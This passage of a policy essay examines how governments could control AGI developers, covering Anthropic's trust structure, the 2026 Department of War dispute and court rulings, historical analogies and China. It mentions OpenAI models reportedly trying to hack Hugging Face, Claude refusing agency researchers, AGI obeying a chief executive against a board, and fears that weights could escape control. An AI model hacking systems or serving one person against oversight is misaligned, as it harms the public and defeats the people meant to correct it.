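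A government may also not want to restrain a company that makes it stronger. Reis draws on international political economy, the study of how states and markets shape each other, to argue that states often have more reason to rely on powerful firms than to constrain them. For example, the United States had a near-monopoly on the internet's information flows, and it chose to privatise the technology and exploit it for surveillance rather than regulate it jointly with other countries. A president who saw an AI company as America's best weapon against China would have a similar reason not to restrain it.

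If the government stepped in late, it might not get everything. A model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, and ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines. Barnett says that proving every copy is gone is an unsolved problem. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, depending on the estimate, so executives who escaped with the weights would need fewer and fewer chips to carry on.

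*The Closing Window* is mainly about whether governments could jointly restrain AI around the world, which is harder than one government controlling a company on its own soil. Smuggled chips and uncooperative foreign states, two of Barnett's main worries, matter much less for domestic control. At the present speed of AI progress, the American government could probably still stop any American developer. In an intelligence explosion, it might have only weeks to act and would need inspectors already in place.

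A government's ability to take over a company's AI is less reassuring to other countries than it sounds, because the government would then control the AI itself. Forethought expects a government to intervene if a private project gets close to this kind of power, and fears that the result would be a hasty state project without allies. This is one of its tentative reasons for preferring a government-led project from the start.

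### Who would give the orders

If the government did not step in, the company's own rules would determine who controlled the AI. Forethought objects that corporate governance was neither designed nor tested to hold political power. A private developer would probably make its AGI obey either the chief executive or the company's governance rules. Forethought thinks obedience to the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. Obedience to the company's rules would be safer, but the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them all. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders, a tiny part of society, would have the final say.

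A board's main power over a chief executive is dismissal, which works because the staff then take orders from someone else. If AI did most of the work and obeyed the chief executive personally, the chief executive might keep control of the company even after the board voted to dismiss them.

A board can fail to remove a chief executive even when people do the company's work. In November 2023, the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave way, Altman returned, and the members most concerned with safety lost their seats, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*.

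In a paper described in Gioino's article, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI's board to that of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever lost billions in market value amid boycotts and divestment, then overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights. Fried argues that in both cases the directors protecting the mission achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

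OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are largely supervising themselves. Fried says Altman chose the current board. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general, who oversee its safety commitments, to change the deal if its structure deterred investors.

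OpenAI's staff decided the outcome of its 2023 dispute, because the company was worth little without them. Staff can also restrain a company. Reis describes how Google employees pressed their employer in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, but notes signs that workers now resist military contracts less. AGI that could replace the staff would remove their leverage. The outcome of a dispute like OpenAI's would then depend on whose instructions the AI followed.

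### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and designed a more elaborate system. The company has five classes of shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | The seven co-founders, through a joint company | 50.1% on general matters |
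| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | No votes, except where the law requires them |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees can't fire the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. But they choose a majority of the board, which has the power to fire him.

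The founders own about 10% of the company but control general shareholder votes, including the election of the other three directors. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can direct it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, whose share sale concentrated power in Elon Musk.

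The trust can therefore formally replace the chief executive against the founders' wishes, but its board majority has been fragile. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, which left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat, but it would lose that majority of one if a trust-appointed director resigned or sided with management.

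Others can also override the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article by the trust's designers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that a supermajority of stockholders could check the trustees, and that the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. On thezvi's reading of the 2026 prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Before the listing, loops found no override mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public.

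Fried approves of the power to end the trust, because trustees who know they can lose their positions won't push investors too far. That makes sense for an ordinary company, but the power is a serious weakness if the trust's job is to restrain the people who control AGI, since those people include founders and employees.

The trustees also choose their own successors, so neither the public nor any government has a say in who they are. The trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules. The company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Once most of the founders have left, their special share will lapse and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

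These arrangements protect Anthropic from outside investors more than they protect outsiders from Anthropic. They spread power among several people, which is better than leaving it with one. The trust's designers called it a kind of modest experiment in 2023, and it has not yet had a public dispute with the founders. Wider share ownership would not change much by itself, because Class A shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust.

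### The East India Company

Chesterman's comparison of AI firms to the East India Company is useful because that company governed a country, and its own government eventually took control of it. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. Its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes across Bengal and neighbouring provinces. By 1803 it had an army of about 260,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

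The British government was quick to claim a share of the money, demanding £400,000 a year from 1767, but it took some control only when the company got into financial trouble. Famine struck Bengal in 1769 and 1770, a credit crisis hit London in 1772, and the company asked for a rescue. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act of 1773. The act required the company's directors to show ministers their correspondence about the government of India, created a governor-general for Bengal, and provided for a supreme court in Calcutta. But ministers still couldn't give the company orders, and letters between London and India took about six months to arrive.

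In 1783 Charles James Fox made a bolder attempt, proposing to hand the company to commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against the bill, and George III let the House of Lords know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy. The bill's defeat brought down the government. William Pitt's compromise, the India Act of 1784, created a Board of Control, run by ministers, that could direct the company's civil, military and tax affairs in India, while the directors kept control of its trade and most appointments. By the definition used here, the government of British India was then under state control, although private shareholders still owned the company.

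Parliament ended the East India Company's monopoly on most trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trading rights in 1833. In 1857 a rebellion began among the company's Indian soldiers. The Government of India Act of 1858 transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown.

This history supports Forethought on the main point. The company had a huge army, but Parliament never had to fight it, because the company needed its charter, loans and the protection of the Royal Navy. The history also shows how slowly a government can act. Nineteen years passed between the grant of tax rights in Bengal and the act that put ministers in charge, and another 74 before the Crown took over completely. The company had friends in Parliament, where many members owned its shares.

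In some ways, a government could control an AI company more easily than Britain could control the East India Company. The AI company's headquarters would be hours from the capital, and it wouldn't have an army on another continent. But its power could grow within months, and it could copy its main asset, unlike the East India Company's territory in Bengal. The East India Company also needed soldiers and clerks, who could refuse orders or rebel, and AGI might remove that constraint.

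When Parliament took over India from the East India Company, Indians remained under foreign rule and Britain became more powerful. Similarly, if the US government nationalised an American AI company, countries that had feared domination by the company could face domination by a more powerful United States.

### Starlink in Ukraine

More recently, SpaceX came to make decisions of war through its satellite internet service, Starlink, in days rather than decades. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a cyberattack disabled another satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Ukraine's digital minister appealed on social media to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, and the company switched on Starlink in Ukraine within hours. The army soon relied on it for communications and for flying drones.

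In September 2022, Ukraine sent sea drones packed with explosives towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Walter Isaacson first wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that Musk had ordered engineers to turn off Starlink coverage near the coast. Isaacson then corrected this, saying that coverage there had never been on and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to enable it. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later added that American sanctions had barred the company from serving Crimea.

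Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage that month in areas including parts of Kherson, during a Ukrainian counter-offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said it had taken steps to limit Ukraine's ability to control drones with Starlink. The Pentagon announced in June that it had bought Starlink services for Ukraine, which gave the American government a contract it could enforce.

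The refusal over Crimea shows that a company can affect a war without an army or any intention of ruling anyone. Ukraine depended on one supplier and had no time to replace it. The American government could have ordered SpaceX to enable coverage or to refuse, but there is no public sign that it did either. It may have been content with the result, since it was also worried about escalation. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a company could defy its own government, but better evidence that a company can make an important decision before its government has decided what it wants.

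Starlink carries messages, and SpaceX's main choice was where to provide it. A company with AGI could make much finer choices, such as helping an army with its logistics but not its targeting, or giving one side a slightly worse model. The customer might not notice, whereas Ukraine could tell when a Starlink terminal had lost its connection.

### Technology firms as geopolitical powers

*The Technopolar Moment*, a 2021 essay in Foreign Affairs by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, argues that the largest technology companies have become geopolitical powers in their own right because they exercise a form of sovereignty over a digital space that states don't fully control. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Donald Trump's accounts, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network popular with his supporters, although no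 court or law required them to.

Stephen Walt, a Harvard international relations scholar, replied in Foreign Policy that technology companies won't remake the global order, because states still have territory and armed force and the companies operate under their authority. China had exercised that authority in 2020, when its regulators halted a share sale by the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have been the largest in history. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised the regulators a few days earlier.

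Reis takes a middle position, arguing that corporations pursue their own interests internationally much as states do, but that governments also use companies' networks and supply chains to increase national power. This account fits the case of Starlink better than Bremmer's essay or Walt's reply does. SpaceX made its own decisions, and it also gave the United States a way to help Ukraine that no other country had.

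Bremmer's *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025) argues that technological and state power are merging, as tech leaders gain influence inside the American government and China's government brings its companies under control. Musk is the obvious American example. Chesterman notes that Musk's companies dominate satellite internet and space exploration, that he owns a global media platform, and that President Trump offered him office space next to the White House.

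Such a merger is a problem for Forethought's argument, which relies on the government watching the company from outside. An official who owes his position to a chief executive has little reason to stop that executive, and a president could use the company's AI to get around the courts and Congress. The government would still have far more force than the company, but that wouldn't protect anyone if the people in charge of the government wanted the company to succeed.

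## How a government can take control of a private developer

A government can direct much of what an AI company does without owning it. It can attach conditions to a contract, refuse an export licence or order the company to serve it first. It would need to seize the company's offices and data centres only in an extreme case. The table lists the main American tools, from the mildest to the most forceful.

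| Tool | What the government gains | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing terms | The uses written into the contract | Its other customers, and the right to refuse the contract |
| Security clearances and embedded staff | Knowledge of the company's work, and a say in who does secret work | Its decisions about training and release |
| Export licences | A veto over sales to particular countries | Its business at home |
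| Defense Production Act | First call on the company's products, and information about its work | Ownership, payment, and whatever capacity is left over |
| Shares and vetoes | Part of the profits, and any votes or vetoes in the deal | Everyday management |
| Exclusion from contracts | Distance from a supplier it distrusts, and a warning to others | The model, and its customers outside the government's supply chain |
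| Seizure | The weights, the data centres and the power to give orders | A claim for compensation |

### How the tools work

Purchasing terms give a government the least control over a developer because the company can decline the contract. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At its latest rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $200 million in little more than a day.

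Security clearances let officials look inside a company. The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Staff also move between companies and the government. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. In 2025 the US Army made executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time lieutenant colonels. People like these may bring the government's views into a company, but the influence may just as easily run the other way.

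Export licences matter most to companies that need foreign customers. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The government can also require licences for AI models. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required them for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

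The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. The act also lets the government demand information. President Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that made developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025.

It is less clear whether the act could force a developer to drop its limits on how customers use a model. The regulations let a company reject an order from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and a developer could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that it is only ordering a product the company already makes. It would have more trouble demanding a retrained model, since that would be a new product.

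The main legal limit on seizure comes from the Supreme Court's 1952 ruling in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April of that year, during the Korean War, a strike threatened to shut down the steel industry, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's mills. The companies sued, and the Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no such power. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected giving presidents a power of this kind. Justice Hugo Black wrote that Truman's role as commander-in-chief did not entitle him to take private property to keep production going.

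A president can't seize an AI developer simply by calling it vital to national security. Congress could pass a law allowing it, but the Fifth Amendment would require fair compensation. For Anthropic, which investors valued at almost $2 trillion when it listed, compensation could exceed a quarter of annual federal spending.

Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer, the 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, protects AI companies less well than steel companies. The Supreme Court decided the case 55 days after Truman's order, and the owners got their mills back largely unchanged. Officials who held an AI developer for 55 days could copy its model weights, and returning the buildings wouldn't undo that.

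### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government threatened Anthropic with one of these tools and used another. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the military used Claude.

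In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to include similar language in every AI contract it signed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still do great harm. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

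On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. If the company refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed formal designations under two laws, and that week the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

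The government's argument was about who should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said that unelected executives should not have one. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, wrote the memo justifying the designation and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for permission to go past one of the limits.

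Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record link this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

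Negotiations continued during the public dispute. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why the two courts disagreed

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March, because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority over cases under one of the laws. A California court suspended the government's actions on 26 March, but the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation before it. In the order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of a court managing the military's AI supply during the U.S. war with Iran.

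| | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
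| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the exclusion |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access a model, alter it or shut it down remotely once the military had installed it. Claude does not change by itself, and the military and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government had backed away from its claim about a back door. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

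The remaining reason was the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin traced to the company's public criticism. The department had accepted the two limits for two years while praising Claude and clearing Anthropic for secret work, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. The department was free to buy its AI from someone else, but she found that the 2010 law did not let Hegseth stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

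Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, they held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the 2018 law covers this even if Anthropic means well. They considered it irrelevant that an installed model never changes, because the military would need newer versions, which Anthropic would also train.

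The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), identifies two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. The majority found it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. But both incidents look minor in the California record. The researchers, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Anthropic suggested that the other incident was a misunderstanding.

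Lin thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. This is good evidence that the department did not really fear sabotage, but it is a weaker reply to the D.C. Circuit because a supplier can be both essential and unreliable.

The courts could differ about supply chain risk because the two laws are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit said it had no quarrel with Lin's conclusions under the narrower one. They also differed about free speech, even though the same First Amendment applied in both cases. Lin found that the government would not have acted as it did if it had not wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its public stance. The D.C. Circuit thought Anthropic's refusal of a contract term was enough to explain the exclusion. Lin was also judging other government actions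 besides the designation, including social media posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics and announced a much wider ban.

The D.C. Circuit's reading of the law gives the government power over every AI developer, because they all shape what their models will do. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a supply chain risk too. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, and that openly enforcing a contract was neither. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critique by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics contractor would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

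Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026). Courts seldom grant such requests, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

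The designation under the 2018 law stands, but by mid-October the department had not posted the formal exclusion order that Steptoe says it needs to apply the ban broadly.

### Who depended on whom

At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that the department had many other suppliers to choose from. Events over the following months supported both statements. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Hegseth's own ban required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities.

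But the department also found alternatives. OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break with Anthropic. By 20 November, Michael could say that the department was not using Claude for "war activities", so the government had needed Anthropic for only months.

Anthropic feared losing much more than one contract. It told the California court that the full set of bans could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the dispute. The injunction of 26 March limited the damage, so nobody knows how much harm the full set of bans would have done. Anthropic kept growing quickly and listed on the stock market while one designation was still in force.

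Each side could manage without the other because the department had other suppliers and Anthropic had other customers. Neither got what it asked for. The government still couldn't use Claude for everything the law allowed, and Anthropic lost most of its military work.

The outcome might be different if one company had AGI and its competitors were far behind. Excluding that company would hurt the government more than the company, and could leave the country's armed forces weaker than those of a rival state that used its own best AI. The government would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act or ask Congress for the power to seize the company.

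Exclusion is more useful as a threat to other companies. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without warning or formal findings. A developer that earns more from the government than Anthropic did, or has less money to spend on lawyers, would probably accept "all lawful uses" without resisting.

### Government shareholdings

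The United States has recently begun buying shares in companies it considers strategic. In August 2025 President Trump called on the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel to resign. Two weeks later, Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9% stake for $8.9 billion, most of which was grant money the government had already awarded to Intel under a law to support American chipmaking. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. The stake gave it a share of any profits but very little formal control, although the president had been able to put pressure on Intel's management before the government owned any shares.

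A government can also get control with almost no ownership. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a single "golden share". It carries no claim on profits, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer could give the government a veto over the sale of the company, the export of its weights or the release of a new model.

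To direct OpenAI or Anthropic, the US government would need to change the company's rules as well as buy its shares. OpenAI and the government have reportedly discussed a 5% government stake, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public stake of 50%. The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors, so a 5% shareholder would have little say unless the deal included special rights. At Anthropic, a government that bought half of the Class A shares would have only about 25% of the votes on general matters, while the founders would keep 50.1%.

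Supporters of public ownership argue that taxpayers funded much of the early research and should share in the profits, especially if AI takes their jobs. Shares would bring in money even if AI companies became good at avoiding taxes. Voting shares would also give elected officials a say in decisions that affect everybody. Under ordinary regulation, they get that say only after a company has acted.

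Opponents reply that a government with shares in one developer has a reason to protect it from competitors and regulators. Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, argued in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should generally be free to try new technologies without first asking officials. Public ownership goes against that principle because officials would decide which experiments to fund as well as which to forbid. The conflict of interest is serious with a 50% stake. A small stake without votes would give the government less reason to favour the developer, but also less control over it.

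### The White House accord

The White House has also asked companies for promises. On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

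The six companies have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Officials now learn about a company's progress mainly when the company chooses to tell them. Auditors could help, but how much will depend on what the companies let them see and whether the auditors report to the government. The companies still make all their own decisions about training and release. But their promise is not entirely voluntary, because the president they made it to had just shut one of the signatories out of military work.

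### How China directs its AI companies

China's government uses many of the same tools, but it can combine them more easily, and companies have much less chance of stopping it in court. It starts by setting public goals, such as the State Council's target of AI supremacy by 2030 in the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The science ministry then named companies to develop particular fields, including Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management and Tencent for medical imaging.

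Chinese regulators also review some AI services before they reach the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. American developers have no general duty to get government approval for their chatbots' output.

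China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Its Company Law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate within them. State funds have also bought stakes of about 1% in subsidiaries of companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with a board seat. These stakes work somewhat like the golden share in U.S. Steel.

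Officials can intervene without a new law or a public order. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The aim was apparently to help Chinese chipmakers, even if AI developers had to use worse hardware for a while. A government that can do this can forbid its companies from doing things and can also, to some extent, direct how they train their models.

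Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that who owns a Chinese firm is a poor guide to the state's influence over it. Private firms need officials' goodwill to grow, so they have reason to do what the state wants, while state-owned firms can sometimes resist. Their argument fits AI well, since private shareholders own most of the leading developers and the government can still block a product or influence which chips they buy.

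The Chinese government's control also has limits. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang describes a cycle in which officials leave technology companies alone, crack down harshly, and then relax because the economy needs those companies. The halted Ant Group share sale came at the start of one such crackdown. Officials also depend on Moonshot, DeepSeek and their competitors to keep up with American AI, and too much interference could slow these companies down. Even so, China's developers are closer to state control than American developers.

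### The US Navy and the Radio Corporation of America

A government can also help create a private company in order to gain on another country. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's undersea telegraph cables, and the British company Marconi dominated long-distance radio. When war came, Britain cut Germany's cables and intercepted its messages. American naval officers did not want to depend on a foreign network, even a friendly one.

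The US Navy took over the country's commercial radio stations in 1917 and hoped to keep radio under government control after the war, but Congress refused. Meanwhile, Marconi was negotiating to buy transmitters from General Electric, an American company, along with exclusive rights to use them. The transmitters were among the best long-distance models in the world. In April 1919, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper asked General Electric not to go ahead with the deal.

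General Electric agreed, but it needed another customer for the transmitters. With the Navy's encouragement, it bought out Marconi's American subsidiary and used it to form the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) that October. RCA's rules limited foreigners to 20% of the shares and required its directors to be American citizens. They also let a government representative attend board meetings, and Bullard took that role.

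The Navy got an American radio network without paying for it, and Britain lost its chance to control long-distance radio the way it controlled telegraph cables. General Electric and its partners got a dominant position in a new industry and kept it until an antitrust settlement broke up the group in 1932. The Navy had no power to forbid the sale to Marconi, so it relied on persuasion and on General Electric's interest in owning the network.

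A government could treat an AI developer similarly, keeping foreign buyers out and offering contracts or protection in return for a voice on the board. Other countries would then face a company that served its host government's aims, even though that government owned none of it. But Marconi's American subsidiary sold its business partly because it saw that the Navy would not let it keep its position. A foreign AI developer with its data centres and staff in its own country would be much harder to force out.

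## When a government is in control

The US Navy was content to leave long-distance radio to a private company once the company served the Navy's aims. Some people think that AGI will be too powerful for this arrangement and that the government should direct its development.

### Two proposals from 2024

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected Washington to become frightened of AI around 2026 or 2027. The leading developers would then merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

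Aschenbrenner didn't think the government would have to own the developers. It might deal with them as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them and the cloud companies. Either arrangement would still be state control if officials decided how to train and use the AI. He expected companies to develop civilian uses later, as Boeing did when it built the 707 airliner after years of making bombers.

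In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. In the first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, it asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All 12 members approved the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

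The Commission was vague about what it wanted. It defined AGI partly as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence. It proposed multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating", the highest priority the government can give an order under the Defense Production Act. Tong's *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, a Reuters report, notes that the Commission offered no specific investment strategy. The recommendation also did not settle who would direct the research. If the government used only contracts and priority orders, companies could stay in control, with the government as a very rich customer.

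### Two years later

The Commission's AGI proposal made little progress. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reported that the Trump administration and Congress preferred a light touch with the AI industry. In its next annual report, the Commission wanted America to be "Quantum First" by 2030, according to The Quantum Insider's *U.S. Commission on China Calls for ‘Quantum First’ National Goal by 2030* (2025). Its 2026 report concentrates on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Michael Kuiken, who had discussed the AGI proposal with Axios, said in August 2026 that the Commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026).

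When President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, he compared it to the Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to give government laboratories AI tools and data for scientific research, but companies still build the leading models. Critics of the comparison include Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has two years left, and several of the events he thought would lead to a state project have already happened. He expected AI to bring in more than $100 billion a year by about 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI together now exceed that. He also expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking important systems by itself. OpenAI's models tried to hack Hugging Face in July 2026, but two months later the White House settled for voluntary promises and outside auditors.

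He may still be right that the government will change course suddenly. He compared this to the Covid pandemic, which officials played down until March 2020, when Congress approved spending worth more than a tenth of the economy within weeks. But the public could see Covid filling hospitals, while the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only to people who can see its unreleased models.

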